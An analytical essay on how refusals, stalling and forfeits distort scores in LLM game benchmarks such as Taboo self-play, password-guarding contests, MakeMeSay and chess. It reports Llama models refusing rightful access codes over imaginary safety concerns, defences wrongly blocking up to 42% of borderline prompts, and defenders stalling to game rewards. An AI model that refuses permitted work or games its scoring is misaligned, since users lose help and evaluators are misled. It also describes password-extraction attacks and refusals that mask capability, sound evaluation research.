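*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns Adversarial Taboo into a training method called SPAG, in which a model plays both roles against a copy of itself and learns from the results. The researchers chose the game partly because a simple program can determine the winner. The program searches the defender's replies for the target word and its common variants, then checks whether any guess is right.

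Word matching takes little compute and is consistent, but it is a little crude. In a printed game with the target word "vaccine", for example, the defender said "vaccination" in its first reply and play continued. Word matching also can't determine whether a reply is relevant, and SPAG has no other judge. SPAG also drops the forced guess, and a wrong guess now loses the game.

These changes give the defender more reason to withhold a guess. In the original game, a defender loses nothing by guessing on the last turn, because the worst result is the draw it would have had anyway. In SPAG, a defender that is 40% sure of the word on the last turn expects 0.4 points from guessing and 0.5 from making a harmless remark and taking the draw. It should guess only if it is more than 50% sure. In some of SPAG's draws, the defender may therefore have had a correct but uncertain idea of the word, which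 it would have guessed under the original rules.

Cheng and colleagues calculate the win rate as

(wins + 0.5 × draws) / (wins + losses + draws).

The win rate excludes games in which a player didn't strictly follow the rules. The paper doesn't state how many games were excluded or whether a refusal counts as breaking the rules. Even a clear violation could be scored in two ways. Under the players' instructions, an attacker that says the target word loses, but the win-rate rule might exclude the game instead.

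If silence is legal, the formula would give a program that does nothing about the same score as GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues tested their models against GPT-4 using 168 everyday objects as target words, playing each word twice so that both sides attacked and defended. A program that returned a blank line every time would never say the word as a defender. As an attacker, it would give no clues, so GPT-4 could win only by a lucky guess and would lose if it guessed wrong. Nearly every game would be a draw, and the program would score about 0.5.

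### What SPAG's training rewards

Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. The models first learned to imitate the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played against itself, then went through three rounds of self-play with a list of 50,000 common words.

A win earned a reward of 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Learning from negative rewards made the training unstable, so the researchers kept only the games that ended in a win and reinforced the winner's moves. A defender that stalls until time runs out gets a draw, so training neither reinforces nor directly punishes that game.

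A defender that stalls can still earn a reward if it eventually wins. In one printed game, the attacker described a black-and-white creature native to China. The defender replied, "I'm not sure yet, could you provide more clues?" It asked for another hint on the next turn, then correctly guessed "panda" after the attacker mentioned bamboo. LLaMA-2 produced this game after the imitation stage, and the same version of the model supplied the games for the first round of self-play training.

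The training method would reinforce all three of the defender's replies in a game like this. Each turn gets 0.8 times the weight of the next, because later moves are more likely to have decided the result. The weights are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.8 to 1, so the first two replies, which ask for clues, get about 59% of the credit.

Other evidence suggests that stalling did not become the dominant strategy. Games became shorter with each round of training, and Cheng and colleagues point out that their reward scheme encourages quick wins. The models also improved on ordinary reasoning tests, where stalling does not help. LLaMA-2's average across eight tests rose from 49.2 to 52.6, and Baichuan-2's from 54.2 to 56.8. Self-play accounts for only part of the improvement, since a LLaMA-2 model given the imitation training and extra practice on ordinary instructions, but no self-play, reached 51.2.

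The players' replies also became shorter. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, but a short reply is also less likely to contain the target word. They acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study the harmful effects of this training, and that it was unclear whether the models learned to cheat, bluff or use other tricks to win. Counting the stalling replies in each round's transcripts would partly answer that question.

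### How a draw can become a success in training

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses the game under the name Competitive Taboo. This version has no forced guess, and a player who guesses wrong loses. The training set combines 23,000 of the GPT-4 games from SPAG with 9,000 new games that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 played against themselves. The researchers filtered the new games with rule-based checks "to ensure dialogue quality" but don't list the checks, so it is unclear whether this removed games in which a player refuses.

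A sample game from this set shows that a defender can work out the target word and still avoid saying it. The target word was "one". When asked for a number that symbolises unity, the defender suggested "the initial digit used when counting". On the next turn it again described the number without naming it, and then guessed correctly. Its replies are as evasive as those in the panda game, but they clearly show that it had understood the clues.

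The rewards are the same as SPAG's, but some of the paper's training methods use draws differently. One of them, GRPO, compares each game's reward with the average for four games played with the same target word. If a model loses three games and draws one, the average is −0.75. The draw is 0.75 above average, so training reinforces the moves that led to it. If the model wins the other three, the draw is 0.75 below average, and training discourages those moves.

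A reward of 0 is therefore not neutral under GRPO. If a defender usually loses on a word, stalling until the end counts as a success, whereas SPAG would have discarded that game.

Defenders that hold back can also distort the attacker's score. *Foresight Optimization* reports that OpenAI's o3 did fairly well as a defender but poorly as an attacker, and attributes this to weakness in predicting and manipulating an opponent. That may be right, but an attacker also wins less often against a defender that says very little, so a low win rate alone doesn't identify the cause.

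### One silent defender under several sets of rules

The table gives the average score of a defender that refuses every turn and never guesses voluntarily. Scores range from 0 to 1, with a draw worth 0.5.

| Rules | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GameArena | wins every game | 1 |
| Yao and colleagues, if failing the relevance check has no penalty | draws, unless the forced guess is right | 0.5 or slightly more |
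| Yao and colleagues, if failing the check loses the game | loses every game | 0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, if silence is legal | draws every game | 0.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, if silence breaks the rules | every game is void | none |
| *Foresight Optimization* | draws every game | 0.5 (a reward of 0) |

If a draw counts as half a win, a defender that never speaks scores 0.5. Real defenders often score less, because the attacker has the advantage in this game once it hides its intentions. The DocQA defender that held back its top answer and the BERT version both scored 0.36, so they would rank below the silent program even though they could find some of the hidden words.

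Yao and colleagues' own tables avoid this problem by listing attacker wins, defender wins and draws in separate columns. A silent defender would have almost no wins and almost 100% draws, so readers wouldn't mistake it for a good player.

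## Password and codeword games: which side a refusal helps

Refusing to answer helps a model guard a password, as it helped the defender in the Taboo games, but it doesn't help a model trying to obtain one. If a benchmark has each model play both roles, refusals raise a model's score as guard and lower its score as attacker.

ZeroSumEval, the benchmark by Khan and colleagues, includes a password game named after the online game Gandalf. One model, the sentinel, receives a random password and has to keep it secret while holding a conversation with the other model, the infiltrator, which tries to get it. The infiltrator wins if the password is revealed, and the sentinel wins if the conversation reaches the turn limit first.

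A sentinel that answers every message with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" reaches the turn limit without revealing its password and wins, so its refusal value is 1. An infiltrator that gives the same reply loses at the turn limit because it hasn't learned the password, so its refusal value is 0. The sentinel's role includes making conversation, but Khan and colleagues mention no penalty for one that doesn't. They explain in a companion paper that the program calculates scores from the final state of the game, so the result doesn't depend on how either side spent its turns. A model gets up to three attempts if its move is invalid, but a polite refusal is an ordinary message and would presumably count as valid.

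### Good guards or poor attackers

Khan and colleagues ran more than 7,000 matches with 13 models across seven games, including Gandalf, chess and a mathematics quiz. In Gandalf, most models guarded the password successfully, and only a few ever extracted one. The successful attackers were mostly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, such as o3-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Reasoning models also gave away their own passwords most often. The paper shows the outcomes only in a chart and gives no refusal rates.

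Khan and colleagues conclude that models struggle with tasks that need creativity and cannot reliably trick each other. They interpret the reasoning models' mixed results as a sign of a trade-off between creativity and following instructions.

Refusals could produce the same results. An infiltrator that refuses to attack loses, as does one that attacks badly, and talking another system into revealing a password resembles the requests that safety training teaches models to refuse. A model that says little also has fewer chances to leak its own password or draw out someone else's. The reasoning models' record would look the same if they were simply more willing to talk.

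The sentinels' success is hard to interpret for a related reason. Their opponents were either weak or unwilling, so the win rate could mean that the sentinels guarded well or that nobody seriously tested them. People are much tougher opponents. In a 2024 contest between human teams, described below, attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, although those defences protected older models.

### Four players with the same score

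Combining the two roles into one rating makes the problem harder to see. Suppose four players face the same opponents and spend half their games in each role. When they play properly, Models A and B keep the password in 70% of games as sentinel and extract it in 30% as infiltrator. Model C is better, at 90% and 50%. Model B refuses half its games in each role, and Model C refuses 80% of its games as infiltrator because it objects to attacking. The fourth, a null player, refuses every game.

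| Player | Wins as sentinel | Wins as infiltrator | Combined | Combined without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 85% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Null player | 100% | 0% | 50% | none |

Model B's combined score is correct only because two errors cancel. Under the basic formula, its refusals raise its sentinel score by 0.5 × (1 − 0.7), or 15 points, and lower its infiltrator score by 0.5 × 0.3, also 15 points. Model C loses 20 points overall. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results would give all four players the same rating.

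Publishing separate scores for the two roles would expose the null player but also make Model B look like a better guard and a worse attacker than Model A, even though the two are equally skilled. To tell them apart, the organisers would have to count refusals.

The null player's 50% is no accident of the example. Let E be the share of a player's infiltrator games in which it extracts the password, and L the share of its sentinel games in which it leaks its own. Its combined score is

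((1 − L) + E) / 2 = 0.5 + (E − L) / 2.

In ZeroSumEval's tournaments, every model plays every other in both roles. Each extraction by one model is a leak by another, so E − L averages zero and the average score is 0.5. If no sentinel volunteers its password, a null player has an E and an L of zero, so it would score exactly 0.5 and finish ahead of every model that leaks more often than it extracts.

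### A guard that must let someone in

A model can't win by refusing every request if the rules require it to grant some. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game with such a rule. Each player owns a simulated bank account and protects it with an opening instruction, a secret access code that the model must accept, and a closing instruction. Attackers submit text that goes between the two instructions, and they steal some of the money if the language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, replies "access granted".

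Before accepting a defence, the game puts the owner's access code in the same place. The player can save the defence only if the model then replies "access granted". Toyer and colleagues considered a version without access codes, in which the defender would only try to stop the model from ever granting access. They added the codes because real applications have to process inputs and can't just shut the model down.

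A defence has to respond correctly to only one input and can refuse every other message. This is a minimal requirement, but it covers the only useful thing the account has to do, which is admit its owner. Passing the check didn't guarantee that the owner would get in every time, because the model's replies varied slightly and players sometimes had to enter a correct code more than once. Researchers still use the game's records. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) draws on them to study how players reused attacks and revised their defences.

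Toyer and colleagues also built a benchmark from the players' submissions. It measures how often a model resists an attack and, separately, how often it grants access when given the right code, which they call defence validity. These are the results for attacks that try to force the reply "access granted" without the code:

| Model | Resists the attack | Accepts the right code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% |
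| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude 2 | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% | 27.2% |
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 63.7% |

(The table leaves out three models that the researchers used to select the attacks and defences, because the selection affected those models' scores.)

The 7B Llama model, the smallest, ranked second at resisting attacks, well ahead of the 70B version, but it also turned away the rightful owner about four times in five. Toyer and colleagues found that the smaller Llama models often refused because of imaginary safety concerns, so they followed neither the attacker's instructions nor the owner's. The 7B model once rejected an access code on the grounds that it would be unethical to deny someone access because of their answer to a question. Claude 2 tended to treat the correct code as an attack.

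Refusals don't account for all the low figures in the right-hand column. Players wrote their defences for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another model may fail to grant access because it misunderstands the instructions. Toyer and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well partly because it comes from the same company as GPT-3.5 Turbo and so follows similar instructions. They don't count refusals separately from misunderstandings.

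A single score would depend on how the two columns are combined. A null player, which refuses everything, would resist 100% of attacks and accept 0% of codes. Averaging the columns would give it 50%, ahead of all three Llama 2 models. Multiplying them would give it zero. Among the six models, Llama 2 7B would then come last at 13%, with GPT-4 far ahead at 69%. Toyer and colleagues report both numbers instead of combining them, and note that an ideal model scores high on each.

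Refusing can also be risky for a guard. In a second test, where the model had to keep the access code secret, Llama 2 70B resisted only 18.1% of attacks. Toyer and colleagues observed that the Llama chat models wrote long, helpful rejections that revealed parts of their secret instructions. A guard that explains its refusals at length can therefore have a refusal value below 1.

### An entrance exam for defences

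A chatbot has to do more than recognise one code, so a contest built around a chatbot needs to test more than that. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes such a contest, held at a conference on machine-learning security. Teams wrote instructions and output filters to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B from revealing a six-character secret, then attacked each other's defences. The organisers point out that a defence that always replied "I cannot help with that" would be impenetrable.

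To rule this out, the organisers tested each defended model on sample questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ARB, a set of harder reasoning problems. A defence could not significantly reduce the model's performance. Teams could check their defences on a practice sample, but the final test used different questions. The organisers also read the defences and held test conversations, and could disqualify a defence that produced nothing, gave very short answers, stopped answering after a certain number of messages or replied in unnatural language. Teams could not have a filter answer the test questions in place of the chatbot.

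The organisers called their thresholds lenient and said that any defence that left normal conversations unchanged should pass easily, but they didn't publish a number. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted, so 28 (39%) were not accepted. Debenedetti and colleagues don't list the reasons, so it is unclear how many of the 28 refused too much.

Once a defence passes the exam, its usefulness no longer affects its value. Each accepted defence starts with a value of 1 and loses 15% of its current value whenever another team breaks it. A defence that barely passed the exam and one that left the chatbot untouched end up with the same value if the same number of teams break them. This gives teams a reason to make their defences as restrictive as the exam allows.

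The rule did affect how teams designed their defences. To preserve usefulness, WreckTheLine, one of the three prize-winning teams, ended its defence with an instruction to act as a normal, helpful chatbot for every other query. Another winning team noted that telling the model not to respond was effective but could make it less useful, and wrote narrower warnings instead.

However, a defence that refused to discuss passwords at all would lose hardly any marks on the exam, because questions about history or physics rarely mention secrets. Ordinary people do ask about passwords, and the exam doesn't test how the defence responds to them.

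### Charging the guard for every blocked user

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, measured this cost directly. Most of them work at Lakera, the company behind the original Gandalf game, in which people try to obtain a password from a chatbot. The paper treats attackers and ordinary users as separate groups and proposes one measure for each. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers who never succeed. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer then combines them:

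V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR.

The weight λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much the developer cares about users compared with security. A defence that blocks everything has an AFR of 1 and an SCR of 0, so V equals 1 − λ. The paper sets no pass mark and no standard value for λ, so the developer decides how heavily to penalise refusals.

The choice of λ, the weight on usefulness, can determine whether blocking everything is a good strategy. Suppose a defence stops 80% of attackers and leaves 95% of users undisturbed. With λ at 0.5, it scores 0.875, and blocking everything scores 0.5. With λ at 0.1, it scores 0.815, and blocking everything scores 0.9. The two are equal when λ is about 0.17. Below that, blocking everything scores higher even though the formula includes usefulness.

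To estimate how much the defences hinder ordinary users, Pfister and colleagues sent two sets of harmless prompts to the defended models. One set was a random sample of 1,000 everyday requests. The other contained 60 requests that they wrote to resemble attacks, such as a question about good ways to protect a password. The table shows how often two of the defences wrongly blocked these prompts. The first defence is a detailed set of instructions to the model, and the second adds a word filter and another model that checks each exchange.

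| Model | Instructions only, everyday prompts | Instructions only, borderline prompts | All defences, everyday prompts | All defences, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.6% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 11.9% | 2.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The combined defence seems to do almost no harm on everyday prompts with the two better models, but it blocks between a quarter and a third of legitimate requests on borderline prompts. The word filter causes much of this blocking, because it rejects any message containing "password" or "secret". With GPT-4, a defence using the filter and only a one-line instruction also blocked 26.3% of borderline prompts. The borderline figures are rough, since each comes from 60 prompts or fewer. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's 32.2% runs from 21% to 46%.

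Pfister and colleagues first removed the prompts that each model refused even without a defence, so the table includes only the refusals that the defences added. This is the right way to compare defences on the same model. In a tournament between different models, it would leave out the refusals of a model that refuses a lot even without a defence, which is the kind of model a usefulness check needs to catch.

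The completion rate also misses cases where the model still answers, but less well. Pfister and colleagues found that detailed defence instructions shortened replies and changed their content even when the model didn't refuse. They suggest comparing reply length with and without the defence. This measure is crude, because short replies can be good, but it can detect some of the withholding that a count of refusals misses.

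A weighted score can also allow defences that a pass-or-fail rule would ban. Pfister and colleagues tested a defence that ends the whole session after a set number of suspicious messages. With a limit of three, it stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual defence, but it also blocked some legitimate users' sessions. Under the SaTML organisers' rules, a defence could be disqualified for refusing to answer after a certain number of messages. With a weighted score, a developer can decide whether the extra security is worth the blocked sessions.

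A developer can also publish the two measurements without combining them. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, includes a test in which users try to trick a model into revealing a password. GPT-4o kept the secret 85% of the time, GPT-4.5 92% and o1 100%, which a null player would also score. The report also gives the rate at which each model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous. o1 did best there too, at 92%, against 89% for GPT-4o and 85% for GPT-4.5, so a general habit of refusing probably doesn't explain its perfect score on the password test. But the two tests use different prompts, so they don't establish whether o1 stayed helpful while guarding a password.

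### MakeMeSay, where a refusal hides a danger

A refusal can make a guard look too good in a password game and a model look too harmless in a test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI used one such test, MakeMeSay, to assess how well its models could manipulate someone.

The game resembles Taboo, but one player doesn't know that there is a game. One model, the manipulator, receives a codeword such as "crate" or "exhausted" and tries to get the other player to say it. The other player is always GPT-4o, which plays the part of a human. After the conversation, the testers explain the game to GPT-4o and ask it to guess the codeword.

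The manipulator wins if GPT-4o says the codeword and can't identify it afterwards. It loses if GPT-4o never says the word or guesses it at the end. If the manipulator says the word first, the testers record a rule violation. The reported score is wins divided by conversations, so a rule violation counts as zero, the same as a loss. A manipulator that refuses to play never gets GPT-4o to say the word, so a refusal also counts as zero.

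OpenAI ran 32 conversations for each codeword. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time. Deep research, OpenAI's research agent, won 24% of the time with web browsing turned off, less often than GPT-4o did as manipulator. These results are from February 2025, and OpenAI has since released much more capable models.

With a refusal value of 0, the basic formula reduces to (1 − r)s. A model that refuses half its games and wins 72% of the rest would score 36%. On most benchmarks, this would only understate the model's ability. Here the testers want to know how much harm the model could do, so an underestimate makes it look safer than it is. The refusals do offer protection while they last, but a user who could bypass them, or retrain the model to stop refusing, would have a model that wins 72% of its games.

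The usual precaution is to test a version of the model without the safety measures. OpenAI calls this the pre-mitigation version and the finished model the post-mitigation version. For the same purpose, developers also train versions to comply with almost every request. These are often called helpful-only models.

The questions about creating biological threats in the GPT-4.5 document show how much this can matter. Before the safety measures, GPT-4.5 scored 25% on questions about forming a plan, 28% on acquiring materials, 59% on producing them in quantity, 0% on formulation and 19% on release. The finished model scored 0% on all five because it refused. A tester with access only to the finished model could have confirmed that the refusals worked but couldn't have learned what the model knew.

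The version without safety measures doesn't always score higher. On a set of tasks that required operating a computer, it scored 25% and the finished GPT-4.5 scored 40%. Testers therefore have to run both versions and go by the higher score. OpenAI says even these results are lower bounds, since better prompts or further training could bring out more ability.

For MakeMeSay, OpenAI left out the pre-mitigation scores "because the model does not refuse on this task". That is plausible, since getting someone to say "crate" is unlikely to trigger a safety filter. But OpenAI doesn't publish a refusal rate or a breakdown of losses and rule violations. The statement presumably refers to GPT-4.5, so it is unclear whether refusals contributed to deep research's 24%. Even a test version that never refuses outright could withhold as the manipulator, by chatting pleasantly for the whole game without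 steering towards the codeword.

Another approach is to measure willingness on its own. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) counted how often models tried to persuade a user of something clearly harmful, whether or not the attempt would have worked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every request.

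If a persuasion test used these topics and scored every missing attempt as a failure, a model that tried 10% of the time could never score above 10%, however persuasive it was. These rates don't carry over to MakeMeSay, whose codewords are harmless, but the same method would work there. Testers could count how often each manipulator made a real attempt and separately report its win rate in those games. They would need both figures, because a model such as Gemini 3 Pro could try every time and convince nobody.

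## Games decided by illegal or invalid moves: chess and question-setting

A model loses a chess game if it refuses to move or keeps proposing illegal moves. Its opponent gets a full win regardless of how well it played, so a model's chess score depends partly on how often its opponents refuse to move or break the rules. The exhibition tournament that launched Kaggle's Game Arena in August 2025 produced an extreme example.

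Eight language models played a knockout tournament with four games per match. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025), the models received only text, with no list of legal moves, and could not use a chess engine or any other tool. A model that proposed an illegal move got three more tries and forfeited the game if all three failed. PedroPinhata's Chess.com report, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (2025), also gives the total as four attempts.

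### A 4–0 win without a checkmate

In the quarter-finals, OpenAI's o3 beat Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 4–0. No game lasted more than eight moves, and each ended because Kimi K2 failed four times in a row to find a legal move. PedroPinhata writes that Kimi K2 played well while it could follow a standard opening. After that, it sometimes identified where the pieces were but got their moves wrong, and sometimes misread the position altogether.

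The result shows that o3 could keep track of a chess game for eight moves and Kimi K2 couldn't. That is a real difference in ability, but it is very weak evidence of how well o3 plays chess, because o3 never had to convert an advantage or deliver checkmate. A program choosing legal moves at random might also have won the match, since its odd moves would have taken Kimi K2 out of its memorised openings even sooner.

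The other three quarter-finals also ended 4–0. OpenAI's o4-mini checkmated DeepSeek R1 twice, and only the match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus had more checkmates than forfeits. If every game ended in checkmate or forfeit, at least 8 of the 16 were forfeits.

o3's later matches are better evidence of its strength. It won its semi-final and the final 4–0 as well, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. In a game from the final that The Spectator printed, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 each played ten reasonable moves before o3 made a serious mistake on move 11, though it still won. All four of Kimi K2's games had ended before move 11.

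Kaggle planned to rank the models on a separate leaderboard rather than by the knockout. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced that this leaderboard would be based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The organisers later reported over 40 per pair, and Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the resulting rating estimates as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. On the usual Elo scale, that 291-point lead gives o3 an expected score of 84%. If no games were drawn, o3 would win four in a row about half the time, so its clean sweep of the final was unremarkable.

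### How forfeits inflate the winner's score

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove the forfeits. In the basic formula, an opponent's forfeit affects the winner's score the same way as a refusal value of 1. Kimi K2 forfeited every game, so o3 would have scored 100% regardless of its conditional skill.

Forfeits were also common outside the televised games. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) attribute 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Kaggle chess competition to illegal moves. Suppose an opponent that never forfeits beats Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80 of 100 games, with no draws. If the 78% figure applies, about 62 of those wins are forfeits, and the opponent won only about 18 of the roughly 38 games that were played out, or 47%. Counting only those games turns its apparent lead of 241 rating points into a deficit of about 22.

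This correction can go too far, because a model that forfeits may already have been losing. A chess engine can check this by evaluating the final position. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula from the chess site Lichess to convert an engine's evaluation into a chance of winning. An advantage worth three pawns, for example, becomes 75%. Such estimates assume that the player can use its advantage, but language models often waste theirs. In one quarter-final game, Gemini 2.5 Pro had two queens and an enormous lead but gave away several pieces before it delivered checkmate.

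### What changed at Kaggle in 2026

In February 2026, Kaggle added poker and Werewolf, in which an invalid reply brings a milder penalty than losing the game. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, also announced a new chess leaderboard, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places. Kelly presents their large lead over the Gemini 2.5 models as progress in strategic reasoning. Some of that lead may come from making fewer illegal moves, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had lost most of its games that way, but Kelly gives no forfeit counts.

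The chess rule itself seems to have stayed the same. In their 2026 paper, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues still describe repeated illegal moves as losing the game. In an undated guide, Kaggle tells programmers who connect models to its games to leave the legal moves out of the prompt, because the system checks each reply anyway. After an illegal move, the model gets another prompt explaining what went wrong.

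### Why a forfeit still says something about skill

Illegal moves are more likely in some positions than in others, so they aren't pure noise. A game published by Khan and colleagues shows why. In ZeroSumEval's chess, a model gets up to five attempts at each move, with feedback after each failure. DeepSeek's model, playing White, gave check with a knight that also attacked a second piece (a fork). Llama 3.3 70B then failed to produce a legal move and lost.

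A player in check must get out of it on the next move. In this position, Black has 40 moves that follow the rules for how each piece moves, but only five of them get out of check. A player that knew those rules but overlooked the check, and tried five different moves at random, would fail to find a legal one about half the time. In a quiet position, the same player would hardly ever make an illegal move.

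Strong play creates more positions like this, so the opponent deserves part of the credit for some forfeits. Kimi K2's breakdowns also fit this pattern, since they came after it had left the openings it knew. In ZeroSumEval, some models kept games going for up to 50 moves, while others stopped finding valid moves after the tenth.

But DeepSeek's fork was a mistake, because one of Llama's five legal moves was to take the knight with a pawn, which would have won a knight for a pawn. DeepSeek also misdescribed the fork as attacking the king and a rook, when the second piece was a bishop. The forfeit is good evidence that Llama could not cope with a check, but it does little to show that DeepSeek had played well.

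### LLM Chess: more than half of all games end in failed instructions

Kolasani and colleagues measured how often this happens against a very weak opponent. They had 44 models each play 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. At each turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it went through ten exchanges without moving or failed three times in one exchange to give a valid action or move.

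The researchers call these losses instruction-following errors. They include illegal moves, replies in the wrong format, and turns in which the model never made a move. These errors ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models, or about 56% of all games when weighted by the number of models of each kind. The random player checkmated the ordinary models in only 2.8% of games and the reasoning models in none, so nearly every loss was a forfeit. These averages exclude more than ten other models that scored zero, often because of the same errors.

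The main score counts a draw as half a win and a forfeit as a loss. The last column of this table, calculated from the published percentages, excludes forfeited games.

| Model | Forfeits | Draws | Checkmated | Wins | Score | Score without forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 48% | 48% |
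| o3-mini (low effort) | 11 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 37% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 32% | 79% |

Qwen2.5-Max never won a game, yet it finished ahead of DeepSeek R1, which won 7 of the 12 games it completed and lost none of them. Most of Qwen's games reached the limit of 100 moves per side, so it was making legal moves but little progress toward a win. The opponent chose legal moves at random, so a player that did the same would score about 50%. None of the ordinary models beat that score.

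The last column also has problems, because twelve games is a small sample and DeepSeek R1 may have failed in the games that were hardest for it. Still, Kolasani and colleagues found signs that failures to follow instructions can hide chess ability. In some further experiments, models that reasoned well but followed instructions poorly did better when paired with models that had the opposite strengths.

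Counting forfeits as losses makes sense for the researchers' purpose. They use the random opponent as a simple screening test to find out which models can finish a game, then play the best ones against a chess engine. Against the engine, o3 at low reasoning effort earned a rating of about 758, more than 900 points below Kaggle's estimate for o3. The two tests differ in their opponents, their prompts and possibly the model's reasoning effort, so the ratings clearly aren't directly comparable.

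### MathQuiz: winning because the question was bad

Both players can break the rules in chess, but in ZeroSumEval's MathQuiz one player's task is much easier to fail than the other's. The organisers' program picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model playing the teacher has to write a mathematics question with that answer. The program then hides the number and asks the same model to solve its own question. If its answer matches the number, the question counts as valid and goes to the student.

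In one published game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the teacher, asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. The question is sound, and the answer is 439. Llama 3.1 405B failed to answer it after several attempts, so Claude won.

Such wins were rare. The student wins by answering correctly, but also if the teacher fails to set a valid question. Khan and colleagues report that students answered incorrectly in fewer than 10% of games, so students won more than 90%. Let a be the share of games with an invalid question, and b the share of valid questions that the student answers correctly. The student's win rate is

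a + (1−a)b.

Very different students can reach the same win rate:

| Questions that are valid | Valid questions the student gets right | Student's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 92% |
| 40% | 80% | 92% |
| 10% | 20% | 92% |

In the bottom row, a student that never answered would still win 90% of the time. Invalid questions also shrink the differences between students' win rates. If only one question in ten is valid, a student that solves 80% of the valid ones has a win rate only six percentage points higher than one that solves 20%. Dividing correct answers by valid questions would give b, the student's actual success rate.

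Even b depends on the number of attempts. ZeroSumEval allows up to five in MathQuiz. If a student can use all five to answer and the attempts are independent, a 37% chance of success on each is enough to solve 90% of the questions.

Khan and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably write questions that are both valid and hard. But the rules make this difficult for any teacher, because it has to solve its own question and can only win if its opponent can't. Such questions are scarce when the two are about equally good at mathematics. A bad question can also pass if the teacher makes the same error in writing and solving it, and a student that gives the correct answer is then marked wrong.

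PyJail, another ZeroSumEval game, is an extreme example. The defender builds a restricted programming environment with a secret inside, and must first show that it can get the secret out itself. Models managed this less than 2% of the time. The attacker wins by default if the defender fails, so an attacker that refused to do anything would have won about 98% of its games.

### Retries, lists of legal moves and random replacements

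Retries forgive occasional slips. Suppose a model needs 40 moves to finish a chess game, and each attempt at a move has the same independent chance of being illegal. It then forfeits this share of its games:

| Chance that an attempt is illegal | One attempt per move | Three attempts | Four attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 27% | 6% | 1% |
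| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 92% | 72% |

For the model in the middle row, going from three attempts to five removes almost all the forfeits. Forfeit rates from Kaggle, which allows four attempts, are therefore not comparable with those from ZeroSumEval, which allows five.

Real attempts are not independent. If Kimi K2's attempts had been independent, more than half of them would have had to be illegal to give it even a 50% chance of forfeiting within eight moves. But it had little trouble in the opening, so its errors must have been concentrated in particular positions. A model that has misread the board will probably misread it again on the next try. Retries therefore filter out typing errors and momentary lapses but leave most failures to understand the position. Telling the model that a move was illegal also makes the test slightly easier, because it leaves fewer moves to choose from.

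If the model is given a list of legal moves, the test measures even less. The model no longer has to know how the pieces move or notice that it is in check, and it can finish a game by copying moves from the list. In the Llama game, the list would have had only five moves, including the pawn capture. The model still has to choose good moves and reply in the right format.

Kolasani and colleagues tried several versions of this with two reasoning models at low effort, again against the random player:

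| Information about legal moves | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 87% |
| a list on request (the standard set-up) | 62% | 73% |
| a list in every prompt | 68% | 93% |
| list and board in every prompt, so the only action is to move | 72% | 97% |

Grok 3 Mini depended heavily on the list of legal moves. o4-mini scored higher with no list than with one it had to request, although the gap could be due to chance with 30 games per setting. It did best when it had nothing to request, which suggests that it lost some games because it had trouble with the menu of actions. The standard score therefore measures both chess skill and the ability to use an interface. *ChessArena*, another chess benchmark, marks on its leaderboard which entries received legal moves.

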